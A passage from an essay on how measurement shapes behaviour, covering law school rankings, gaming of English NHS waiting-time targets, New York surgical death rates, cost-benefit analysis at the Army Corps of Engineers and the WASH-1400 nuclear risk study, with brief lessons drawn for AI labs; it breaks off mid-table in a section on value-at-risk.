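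Applicants today can also see much more about what happens to graduates. TaxProf Blog notes that law schools must report detailed job outcomes each year to the American Bar Association, which accredits them. These reports separate full-time from part-time jobs, long-term from short-term jobs, and school-funded jobs from the rest. A school that gives its unemployed graduates temporary work can no longer hide this in a single employment rate. The ranking deserves only part of the credit, because the bar association imposed the requirement. U.S. News is less open than the schools it grades, since it sorts graduates' jobs into 45 types without revealing how much each one counts.

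### The withdrawals of 2022 and the new formula

In November 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that Yale and Harvard were withdrawing from the ranking, according to *Law School Rankings and Federal Policies Regarding Disclosure About Affordability*, a Yale policy review article. Many other leading schools followed. Yale complained that the ranking penalized public-interest work, which often pays badly or begins with a fellowship from the school.

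Not everyone believed this. Above the Law's *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* argues that schools could do more for public-interest careers by not leaving students with six-figure debts. The Indiana Lawyer's *Rankings revolt* reports speculation that, because the Supreme Court seemed likely to ban race-based admissions, Yale and Harvard wanted to escape a ranking that rewarded high test scores before they changed how they admitted students. It also quotes Karen Bravo, dean of Indiana University's McKinney School of Law, who called the revolt "a question of power". Unlike most other schools, the top schools had enough money and prestige to withstand any consequences.

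Withdrawing did not remove a school from the list, because U.S. News could still use the data that schools had to give the bar association. In 2023 the magazine cut the weight of reputation and selectivity in its formula and made jobs and bar exam results worth more than half of the total. The change also at least partly met Yale's complaint about fellowships. Under the method that TaxProf Blog (2026) describes, a full-time, long-term fellowship funded by the school earns full credit if the job requires a law degree or a bar licence. Further graduate study also earns full credit. The formula gives the same credit to fellowships that are valuable public-interest jobs and to those that may exist mainly to improve the employment figures.

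The new formula rewards results that matter more to students than a dean's opinion of a rival school. It also makes schools' ranks change more. Frye and Ryan (2025) point out in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* that reputation barely changes from year to year, while job and exam results do. They suggest that U.S. News wanted a more volatile ranking to keep law schools interested, but offer no direct evidence. In April 2026, Yale lost first place for the first time.

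Frye and Ryan also tested whether students still cared about the U.S. News ranking. They ranked schools by the grades and LSAT scores of each entering class from 2014 to 2023, and found that a school that rose in U.S. News generally did not enroll a stronger class the following year. For changes in rank between 2014 and 2021, the correlation ranged from −0.12 to 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that the ranking has become largely irrelevant to applicants, who can now find information elsewhere, and that schools can safely ignore it.

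Differences between the two studies could explain much of the apparent contradiction with Sauder and Lancaster. Sauder and Lancaster found effects mainly on applications and among the top 50 schools, in a period when applicants had fewer alternatives. Effects of that size would be hard to see in a simple correlation across all schools, especially if most changes in rank are noise. Frye and Ryan also acknowledge that deans might respond to a fall in rank by reshaping the next class. If a dean spends heavily on scholarships to recruit high scorers after a bad year, the class may improve just as the rank declines, and the correlation will be close to zero or negative even though the dean is responding to the ranking.

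Other evidence suggests that applicants never cared as much about rankings as administrators assumed. Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022) describes a study of all law school applications from 1989 to 2017, which found that applicants responded to rank mainly at the very top schools, such as Harvard, Stanford and Yale. Administrators elsewhere may have spent years reorganising their schools to please students who cared more about cost or location.

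The new formula also offers a way to test how much the ranking influences schools. It cut the weight of test scores from 12.5% to 5%, although the scores were no less useful for predicting performance in law school. If schools had given scholarships to high scorers because of the ranking, those scholarships should have shrunk after 2023, and spending on bar exam preparation should have grown. Frye and Ryan's data end too early to show whether this happened. Schools clearly still follow the ranking, however. FindLaw reports that 157 of the nearly 200 schools in the 2026 survey responded to confirm or correct their figures.

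## What did targets and league tables do to hospitals?

Between 2001 and 2005, the British government published annual ratings of hospitals in England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS). Managers whose hospitals did badly risked losing their jobs, whereas U.S. News could embarrass a law school but had no power to dismiss its dean. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no such ratings, so researchers had a comparison group, which the law school studies lacked.

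### How the star ratings worked

The ratings gave each NHS trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals or an ambulance service, between zero and three stars. Officials based them on about 50 measures. A few were key targets, and a trust that failed them could get zero stars however well it did on everything else. The others made up a "balanced scorecard", which included death rates, readmissions, and surveys of patients and staff. *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) reports that six of the nine key targets for hospitals concerned waiting times. The other three covered finances, cleanliness and the working lives of staff, so none measured whether treatment worked.

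Waiting times were a sensible priority because in the late 1990s patients could wait 18 months or more for an operation, which angered the public. The government set a maximum wait of 18 months for planned admissions in March 2001, then shortened it in steps to nine months by March 2004 and six by the end of 2005.

In the first year of star ratings, 12 hospitals got no stars. The health secretary called them the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that nurses at one hospital with no stars asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Trusts with three stars won public praise and more freedom from central control.

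Much of the research on the ratings comes from Gwyn Bevan, who helped develop them while on secondment to the health regulator, as LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* explains. He had inside knowledge but also some stake in how the ratings were judged. His papers are nonetheless among the main sources of evidence that trusts gamed the system.

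### What improved

In 2002, 23% of patients in accident and emergency departments spent more than four hours there. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments. Long waits for planned admissions fell even more sharply. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that 67,000 people had been waiting over a year in March 1998, and 24 in March 2005.

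Hospitals may have overstated some of the improvement in emergency department waiting times. They reported that 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had been dealt with in that time. Two years earlier, the survey figure was 69%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but their answers suggest a real improvement, though much smaller than the official one.

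Ambulance services' efforts closely followed the ratings. Their most important target was to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but most services ignored it until it began to affect their star ratings in 2002. Bevan and Hamblin counted how many of the 31 or 32 English services met each standard before and after that change.

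| Standard | Place in the ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | Services meeting it, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 22 |
| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 21 |
| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Balanced scorecard | 13 | 11 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

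When officials dropped the target for other emergency calls for six months in 2004, response times to those calls got worse. The calls were no less urgent than before, so dropping the target is the most likely explanation. But services' performance on work that did not count toward their star ratings mostly stayed the same while their performance on the key target improved.

### England against the rest of the United Kingdom

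The English improvement probably didn't come from extra money, since all four UK countries increased health spending substantially at about the same time. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland more rigorously, using hospital records from 1997 to 2004. They measured how waits changed in England after the targets began and subtracted the change in Scotland, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. They estimated that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and long waits, at the 90th percentile, by 55 days. Hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment than they otherwise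 would have, so they had not shortened waits simply by turning people away.

Besley and his co-authors made the same kind of comparison with Wales, where managers widely believed that a hospital with long waits would get extra money. They found that the English targets had almost eliminated the longest waits, but partly because hospitals treated patients close to the limit first, which left more patients waiting between three and nine months. In the first two years, average waits would have been up to a month shorter without this reordering. The effect had disappeared by the fourth year, perhaps because hospitals could by then treat more patients.

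Ambulance services in all four UK countries eventually had the same eight-minute target, but only England's met it. The others reached fewer than 60% of life-threatening calls in time. When the Welsh service missed its 75% target, the government lowered it to 65% and then to 60%. The service missed those targets too, even though it spent more per person than rural services in England.

These comparisons show that publishing a target did little by itself, but not which part of the English system made the difference, because England introduced public shaming and the threat of dismissal together. An experiment in Wisconsin, which Bevan and Hamblin describe, suggests that shaming can work without that threat. Judith Hibbard and her colleagues published a ranking of 24 hospitals, gave a second group of hospitals their results privately, and gave a third group no results. The publicly ranked hospitals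 made significantly greater efforts to improve. Their managers correctly expected not to lose patients, but those at hospitals with poor scores worried about their reputation.

Waits also fell sharply in Wales and Northern Ireland in 2004 and 2005, and Bevan and Hood suspect that the English results had put pressure on the governments there. LSE reports that Scotland eventually matched England after holding its hospitals more strictly to their targets. These improvements support the view that accountability mattered, but they make the later years less useful for comparing England with the other UK countries.

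### How managers gamed the targets

Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, then the regulator, found that one ambulance service had altered its records so that responses slightly over the eight-minute target appeared to have met it. The commission then plotted the response times of every English service. In accurate records, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times lengthen. But in about a third of services the number dropped suddenly just after eight minutes, and in some it spiked at exactly eight minutes. Staff had apparently changed the times of ambulances that arrived a little late.

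The commission estimated that even the worst of this added no more than 6% to a service's reported performance, while improvements since 1999 had been as large as 20%, so it doesn't explain most of the gain. More seriously, each service decided for itself which calls were life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%, so they were not all meeting the same target. Critics also alleged that some services had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more people in eight minutes.

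Bevan and Hood drew on inspections, audits and surveys of doctors to describe how hospitals gamed their targets. Some cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while officials measured emergency waits. Others kept patients in ambulances outside the building until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of entering. That improved the hospitals' figures but left fewer ambulances free to answer calls. Another target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted as an emergency, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

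The worst documented harm was in Bristol, where an eye department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

Bevan and Hood describe four situations that look alike when an organisation reports meeting its targets. Three of them are bad, and all three occurred in England. In Bristol, achieving good results for new patients made care worse for other patients, whose care nobody was measuring. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances, which met the wording of the four-hour target but defeated its purpose. Some ambulance services missed their target and changed their records to hide it.

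It is harder to say how common gaming was. In the studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations did it. But nobody audited the figures systematically, and much of the evidence came to light by chance. The government had little reason to look more closely, since it also wanted the figures to improve.

### Did unmeasured care get worse?

Doctors and commentators had predicted that hospitals would neglect whatever the targets left out. Propper and her colleagues checked several measures for signs of this and mostly found none. Emergency admissions did not fall, and hospitals did not send patients home sooner. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points compared with Scotland, against an average rate of 1.7%. Among heart attack patients, they fell by 2.1 points, against an average of 15.8%.

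Propper and colleagues found that hospitals under more pressure took more people off the waiting list, either temporarily or for good. For each additional percentage point of patients at risk of breaching the target, a typical hospital removed about 14 more people per quarter and suspended about eight more. They saw no sign that this harmed patients, and thought it might simply reflect better management. But their measures of quality covered only people whom hospitals treated, so the data would not show any harm to someone who came off the list and never had an operation.

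*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) examines the four-hour emergency target at all 155 English hospital trusts. Waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and the study found no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

Later research complicates this conclusion. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) used records from 2011 to 2013, when hospitals were still fined for missing the four-hour target. They found a very large spike in visits ending right at four hours, and estimated that the target shortened visits by 19 minutes, or about 8%, for the patients it affected.

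The target also changed medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests, and admitted some patients to wards where they received little further treatment. These admissions seem to have been made to end the measured wait, and they helped to raise the government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care by roughly 5%. Gruber et al. quote a medical student who complained that "patients are referred to by their time" rather than by name or condition.

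Yet the same target appears to have saved lives. Deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the patients it affected. Gruber and colleagues concluded that this was probably because of faster treatment rather than the extra admissions. The target shortened waits by different amounts for patients with more and less severe conditions but had similar effects on their admissions, and the fall in deaths varied with severity. The fall did not vary with how crowded the wards were, although crowding changed how often the target led to an admission. A target can therefore distort professional judgement and still do more good than harm, if what it measures matters enough.

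A target for one stage of care can shift delays to a later stage. From April 1999, hospitals had to see women with suspected breast cancer within two weeks of an urgent referral. *Effect of the UK government's 2-week target on waiting times*, a study of women with breast cancer in southeast England, found that the wait for a first appointment fell but the wait between that appointment and treatment rose. The total wait hardly changed, and may have got slightly longer.

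### Mid Staffordshire

Critics of targets most often cite Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust. Between 2005 and 2009, staff there neglected patients so badly that one woman often had to wash faeces off her mother's hands. Robert Francis, the barrister who led two inquiries into the hospital, wrote in 2013 of the "appalling suffering of many patients". According to HFMA's *The Francis report*, a summary for health service accountants, he mainly blamed the trust's board for not listening to patients and for tolerating poor care. He attributed this failure partly to the board's focus on national waiting-time targets and on its finances.

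The trust was also trying to become a foundation trust, which would give it more independence, and it had to show that its finances were sound. Edwards and Black argue in *Targets*, an editorial in a medical journal, that this short-term push led to unsafe staffing levels, and that the hospital became so fixated on financial targets that it stopped noticing the consequences. On their account, financial targets did more of the damage than waiting-time targets.

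Mid Staffordshire is consistent with the studies that found little harm. Propper and her colleagues' main comparison ended in March 2004, before the worst period, and a national average can improve while one hospital collapses. The scandal also does not show that targets were enough to cause such a collapse, because every other English hospital faced similar targets and most did not fail in this way. It does show how bad unmeasured care can become without the usual checks revealing it. Regional and national health officials scrutinised the trust's application for foundation status, and the local committees responsible for overseeing the trust detected no systemic failings.

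The measures did give some warning. The trust fell from three stars to none in 2004, which Francis thought should have prompted an investigation, and its death rates later helped to expose the problem. But the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) gives most of the credit to a determined group of patients and relatives who kept complaining until someone acted.

### New York's published death rates

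The English ratings mostly measured how quickly patients got care. Starting in 1989, New York State's health department instead reported each hospital's and surgeon's death rate after coronary bypass surgery. It adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse than those who avoided them.

By 1992, New York had the lowest adjusted death rate of any American state. Mark Chassin, whose account Bevan and Hamblin quote, found that almost all the hospitals responsible for the improvement were ones the reports had identified as unusually bad. Managers at these hospitals disliked the publicity, even though patients did not avoid the hospitals and insurers did not punish them. Mediocre hospitals, which the reports did not single out, largely ignored the same data. Scotland had also been publishing figures on hospital outcomes, but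 deliberately presented them in a way that would not damage reputations, and few staff used them.

The dispute is about whether surgeons improved their results by refusing the sickest patients. Bypass surgery kills about 2% of patients, so a surgeon who does 100 operations a year can expect two deaths, and a third would raise the rate by half. Suppose 900 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a 1% risk of dying and the other 100 have an 11% risk. The hospital can expect 20 deaths, a rate of 2%. If its surgeons turn away half of the high-risk group, the expected rate falls to about 1.5%, even though no surgeon has improved. Adjusting for risk should correct this, but only if the records include everything about a patient's health that the surgeon can see.

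In *Is More Information Better?* (2002, published in a journal in 2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues got around the problem by studying all older patients who might have needed heart surgery, including those who never had it. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which had also begun publishing death rates, with the rest of the country, and found that providers in the two states were selecting patients. According to a University of Bristol summary, severely ill people had fewer bypass operations and received less effective treatments that the reports did not cover.

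One benefit of the reports was that more of the sicker heart patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that, overall, the reports led to higher spending and worse health, especially for sicker patients, at least in the short run.

Both findings could be true. Deaths among surgical patients may have fallen partly because the worst hospitals improved, while people who were refused surgery became worse off. The published rate covered only those who had surgery. An AI developer could mislead readers in the same way by reporting a lower failure rate on a set of tasks after removing the hardest ones without saying so.

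### Crowding at the threshold

England abolished its star ratings in 2005 but kept many of the targets. One now requires that at least 92% of patients on a trust's waiting list have been waiting less than 18 weeks since referral. Quinn studied this target from 2015 to 2020, and Edwards and Black report that far more trusts than expected were right at the 92% threshold, a sign of the same threshold effect as in Soviet industry. Some hospitals seem to have chosen whom to treat next based on the target instead of medical need. Once a patient has waited more than 18 weeks, treating them in week 20 or week 40 doesn't affect whether the trust met the standard in week 19.

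Cancer care shows a similar pattern. *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service* reports that trusts bunched at the threshold of a standard for starting treatment within 62 days of referral in every year from 2010–11 to 2022–23. But the average share of patients treated in time fell from 88% to 64% over the same period. Bunching became less pronounced in the later years, when many trusts could not realistically meet the standard. A target can keep performance near a threshold for a while, but it cannot make up for a shortage of staff and equipment.

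One scheme paid trusts for vaccinating their staff against flu. The level required for full payment went from 75% of staff to 70%, back to 75%, and then up to 80%. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* reports that the cluster of trusts just above the line moved with it each time, so it is unlikely that officials had just happened to set the threshold where trusts would cluster anyway. About 40% of the trusts that narrowly passed in one year narrowly passed again in the next. Many were evidently managing their vaccination campaigns to reach the payment level and not much further.

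### Making targets harder to game

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets, because nobody wanted to go back to the waits that came before them, but they proposed that officials make the details of assessment less predictable. Drivers may know where speed cameras are, but not which ones are switched on or what speed will trigger them. Officials could similarly tell hospitals the general standard but not exactly when or how they would check it, and then publish the method afterwards.

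They use the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients, to show why predictability matters. A statistical check on death rates, applied to past records, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known how many deaths would set off the alarm, he would probably have stayed below that number.

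They also wanted an independent body to audit the figures, and more in-person inspections, including some at random. Staff often know about problems that don't show up in the statistics. In American and Australian nursing homes, an employee gives inspectors a useful tip on nearly every visit. At Bristol Royal Infirmary, where far too many children died after heart surgery in the 1990s, staff were distressed about what was happening and might have told a visiting inspector.

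The evidence for these remedies is thin. Inspections did uncover gaming, including the altered ambulance times and the patients kept waiting outside emergency departments. Besley and colleagues also suggest that inspections and the wider set of indicators discouraged hospitals from sacrificing quality for speed, which would help explain why researchers found so little harm, but they did not test this idea. No English government tried unpredictable measures widely enough to judge them.

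Bevan and Hamblin suggest pairing a target with a measure of the result it is meant to produce. Faster ambulances should help crews restart more patients' hearts after a cardiac arrest. If response times improve and this figure does not, someone should ask how the service achieved its times. Edwards and Black likewise recommend a range of measures, but warn against turning each one into another target. They point to the New York police's crime-reduction system in the 1990s, which initially required commanders to explain the patterns of crime in their areas. Its first leader was more likely to fire a commander for not understanding those patterns than for missing a target. Later leaders demanded more police activity instead, and commanders began gaming the figures.

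Softer penalties might reduce the temptation to cheat. The Health Foundation's *On targets* advises policymakers to rely less on punishment and more on helping hospitals improve. But the systems without penalties, in Wales and Scotland, had little effect, while England's, which had them, greatly improved waiting times. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that any measure strong enough to change behaviour will also tempt people to game it, so its designers should plan for gaming from the start.

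Detecting gaming does not stop it if nobody acts on the finding. The Commission for Health Improvement named Wiltshire's ambulance service among the worst offenders in its study of altered response times. A few years later, after at least two changes of leadership, auditors found that control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 more life-threatening calls.

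## What did quantification do to regulators' view of risk?

The law schools and hospitals were responding to how others measured them. Officials who approve dams, license reactors or supervise banks also calculate their own numbers, both to decide what to allow and to defend the decision afterwards. These numbers can change which dangers the officials notice.

### Cost-benefit analysis at the Army Corps of Engineers

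The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers builds flood defences, harbours and inland waterways. Its engineers were among the first American officials to make heavy use of cost-benefit analysis, which compares the money value of a project's benefits with its cost. The historian Theodore Porter tells their story in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* and argues that officials adopt rigid numerical rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. Engineers can simply say that a dam is worth building when everyone respects their expertise, but when they have powerful opponents they need a rule that seems to leave no room for favouritism.

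The timing fits Porter's argument. In his chapter on the Corps, *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he explains that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the engineers' figures on the agency's authority, so it had little need for standard methods. Around 1940, utility companies and railroads began to attack the figures. Federal agencies also disagreed among themselves. In a Corps oral history, one speaker recalls that "everybody was doing it different" and that committees met repeatedly to find a common approach. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, which is critical of the method, points out that expert officials in France and Britain were better protected from such challenges.

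Congress wanted a rule to restrain its own members, who were tempted to vote for each other's wasteful local projects. The Flood Control Act of 1936 required a project's benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", to exceed its estimated costs. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes Porter's description of the act as a heroic attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits".

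The calculation gave opponents something specific to dispute. For a waterway, the Corps multiplied the tons of freight that barges would carry by the saving on each ton. If barges would carry 2 million tons a year at $3 a ton and the railroad charges $5, the benefit appears to be $4 million a year. But if it costs the railroad $3.50 to carry a ton, the country saves 50 cents a ton, and the benefit is $1 million. The formula is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the ratio cannot tell which saving per ton the planners used. Resources' *Waterway Criteria* reports that a ratio of at least 1:1 had acquired "the authority of dogma" although the methods behind it were open to question. In 1960 the Corps began revising those methods to remove some built-in biases.

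Planners called benefits such as beautiful scenery "intangible" because they were hard to price. They could either describe these benefits in words alongside the benefit-cost ratio, without changing it, or agree on a price and include them. In 1964, federal guidelines valued an ordinary day of outdoor recreation at between 50 cents and $1.50. Planners could then use swimming and boating on a new reservoir to help justify a dam, but the valley it would flood had no equally simple price. The total also did not show who gained and who lost, since under the law planners counted everyone's benefits alike.

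The ratio never fully replaced judgement. *Army Corps' Project Evaluations*, a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the Corps still used economic analysis to identify the option with the greatest net benefits but relied on other analyses for some of its recommendations. The ratio didn't always settle arguments either. According to the Cato Institute, cost-benefit analysis of flood control in Washington State's Chehalis Basin contributed to the deadlock it was supposed to resolve.

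In Porter's history, as in Michael Power's account of auditing, institutions adopted numbers because outsiders demanded them. If the same applies to AI labs, their mostly verbal capability thresholds suggest that outsiders have not yet forced them to give up much discretion. The thresholds would then probably become more numerical as trust in the companies falls, even if the science of measuring AI risks does not improve.

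### Why nuclear regulators wanted probabilities

In the 1950s and 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, mostly did not use probabilities. Its staff listed accidents they considered credible, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and required every plant to have safety systems that could cope with them.

In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The AEC maintained that such an accident was extremely unlikely but admitted that nobody knew its exact probability. A 1965 update, which the AEC did not publish, raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger.

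*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the pressure on the AEC that followed. A senator demanded the unpublished update, a court ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence that the worst accidents were as unlikely as the AEC claimed. The commission's leaders hoped that a study of probabilities would reassure the public. James Ramey, perhaps the most influential commissioner, said of the study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

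Earlier estimates gave regulators little reason for confidence. The manufacturer General Electric had put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain thought it was between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". In 1972 he recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a much larger study.

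### Multiplying along a chain of failures

Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of failures and multiplies their probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, published the results that October. One chain in the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, has three steps:

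- The plant loses its outside electricity supply, which happens about 0.2 times a year, or once every five years.
- The backup system that pumps in water to carry away heat then fails, with a probability of 0.00015.
- Nobody restores the outside supply within about an hour, with a probability of 0.2.

The expected frequency of a core melt by this route is

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 a year,

or about once in 170,000 years of running one reactor.

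The second probability has to be the chance of failure *given* the first step. When outside power is available, the backup system fails with a probability of 0.00004. When outside power is lost, some of the pumps depend on diesel generators, which may also fail. An analyst who used the 0.00004 figure would underestimate the frequency of a melt by a factor of almost four.

Shared causes can produce much larger errors. If two generators each fail one time in 100 for unrelated reasons, they will fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each generator's failures come from a maintenance mistake that disables both, they will fail together more than ten times as often. To find such causes, the team drew diagrams that traced each system's failure back to individual valves, relays and human mistakes.

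### Small breaks and operator error

*WASH-1400*, a history published by the NRC (Bartel, 2016), explains that regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. After a large break, the pressure in the reactor drops quickly, and automatic systems can flood the core with low-pressure pumps. After a small one, water escapes more slowly and the pressure stays high, so operators need different pumps.

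The NRC study estimated how often holes of different sizes would open in the cooling system of a pressurised-water reactor, and how often the core would then melt. These are its figures, converted to events per million years of running one reactor:

| Size of hole | Breaks | Core melts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 inches | 100 | 3 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 300 | 6 |
| ½ to 2 inches | 1,000 | 20 |

In each row, 2% or 3% of the breaks lead to a melt. The smallest breaks cause the most melts because they occur ten times as often as the largest. An engineer who asked only which break was hardest to handle would have missed this.

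Operators also affected the estimated risk. After a large break, they had to realign the emergency cooling system once its first phase was over, and the estimated chance that the second phase would fail depended largely on human error. The team assumed that stress would raise error rates for tasks operators had to perform quickly during an accident.

The analysis also found a fault that was easy to fix. Two valves in a row separated the high-pressure reactor system from weaker pipes that led outside the containment building. If one valve failed open, nobody would know until the second also failed and gave radioactive material a direct path out. The team calculated that testing each valve monthly would make this accident about 20 times less likely. By 1978 the affected plants had already fixed the problem.

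The study estimated the total chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The commissioners had approved the project expecting a figure of one in a million, and Wellock writes that the results were a revelation even to Rasmussen. The study's sponsors had wanted it for public relations, but it identified dangers they were neglecting. That is evidence against a simple version of the narrowing claim, because the team found these dangers by trying to quantify the risk.

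General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the AEC's list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could become serious, so quantification does not deserve all the credit. The study supported that argument with numbers, but regulators were slow to respond. In September 1978, a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis that reviewed the study for the NRC complained that neither the agency's research nor its regulatory priorities adequately reflected the findings on small breaks and human error (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

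### What the headline figures hid

Most politicians and members of the public who read any of the study read only its executive summary. They read there that a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in 5 billion a year, and that an accident at any of 100 plants that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that killed as many. But the nuclear figures came from a model of accidents that had never happened, whereas the figures for plane crashes and fires came from counting actual deaths.

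The summary's graphs of deaths also counted only people who would die soon after an accident. In a table several pages later, the NRC estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance could cause 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Lewis and his colleagues thought the summary did not adequately convey the full consequences, but they credited the main study with being the first to systematically calculate delayed cancers, genetic defects and contaminated land.

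The best-known criticism from Lewis and colleagues was that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its estimates. They were certain of this, although they could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The summary gave its nuclear probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, which for a core melt would mean a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 a year. Lewis and colleagues blamed poor data, weak statistics and the difficulty of quantifying shared causes of failure. At a later meeting, an NRC official said that the team had based its pipe failure rates on comparisons with places like oil refineries, because nuclear plants had so little operating history. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

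The panel also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables, including 628 that were important to safety. It affected many systems at once, and operators had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactor down safely.

Defenders of the study thought it had overestimated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the average risk estimate was probably 12 times too high, but concedes that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The company had worked on the study, so it was not a neutral judge.

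A rough calculation casts doubt on its view. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run a total of about 300 years. At one melt per 20,000 years of operation, the chance of a melt in that time was about 1.5%, or just over 0.1% if the true risk was 12 times lower. The following year, a core partly melted at Three Mile Island. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, however. Robert Budnitz, who had sat on Lewis's panel, judged about 40 years after the study that its estimated frequencies were "more or less right".

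In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. The campaign group WISE International quotes the NRC as saying that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

### How Three Mile Island changed the study's reputation

The worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power began on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (Kemeny, 1979) describes what started it as "an extremely small and unimportant malfunction". The pumps in a secondary cooling system failed, and a relief valve opened to release pressure but did not close again, although the control panel indicated that it had. Cooling water escaped through the valve, operators who had misread the situation turned off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. The President's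 Commission, which Kemeny chaired, concluded that mechanical faults had started the accident and human errors had made it much worse.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island combined a small loss of coolant with operator error, the kind of accident that the 1975 reactor risk study, WASH-1400, had emphasised. The accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report", according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). WASH-1400 had also estimated that a core melt would most likely harm almost nobody outside the plant, and the public received no significant dose of radiation from this one.

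The study had not predicted the actual sequence of events. Bartel notes that the team had analysed a pressurised-water reactor of a different design, and that none of the chains of events in their diagrams included operators turning off pumps they needed because they had misread a meter. Yet the team had been very confident in those diagrams. If somebody asked "what if" about a failure inside the plant that the diagrams did not contain, they wrote, "it is not a meaningful question and need not be considered further". They admitted elsewhere that they could not prove their list was complete, but here they redefined risk to exclude any failure missing from it.

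Probabilistic risk assessment shifted analysts' attention from the dramatic large break to more ordinary failures, but it also gave them a reason to dismiss whatever they had not thought to include. The accident probably did more than the calculation to change regulators' priorities, since they had already had the figures for more than three years when it happened. Even afterwards, they could be slow to act. The study had identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

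The NRC's later policy reduced the risk of relying on the diagrams alone. In 1995 the agency called for more use of probabilistic methods wherever the data supported them, but as a complement to its older engineering rules and multiple layers of protection. Lewis's panel had also recommended tracing possible accident sequences where data were poor, "without pressure to quantify" what nobody could measure. An AI lab could do the same with its threat models, because writing down each step of a possible attack may reveal a missing safeguard even if no one can estimate the probability of any step.

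### Value-at-risk

Banks and their supervisors came to rely on value-at-risk (VaR), which does not describe how a loss would come about. VaR is the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a given small probability over a given period. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on only about one trading day in 100, but VaR does not measure how much more.

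Suppose two invented portfolios have the following results over 1,000 trading days.

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Result on 975 days | No loss | No loss |
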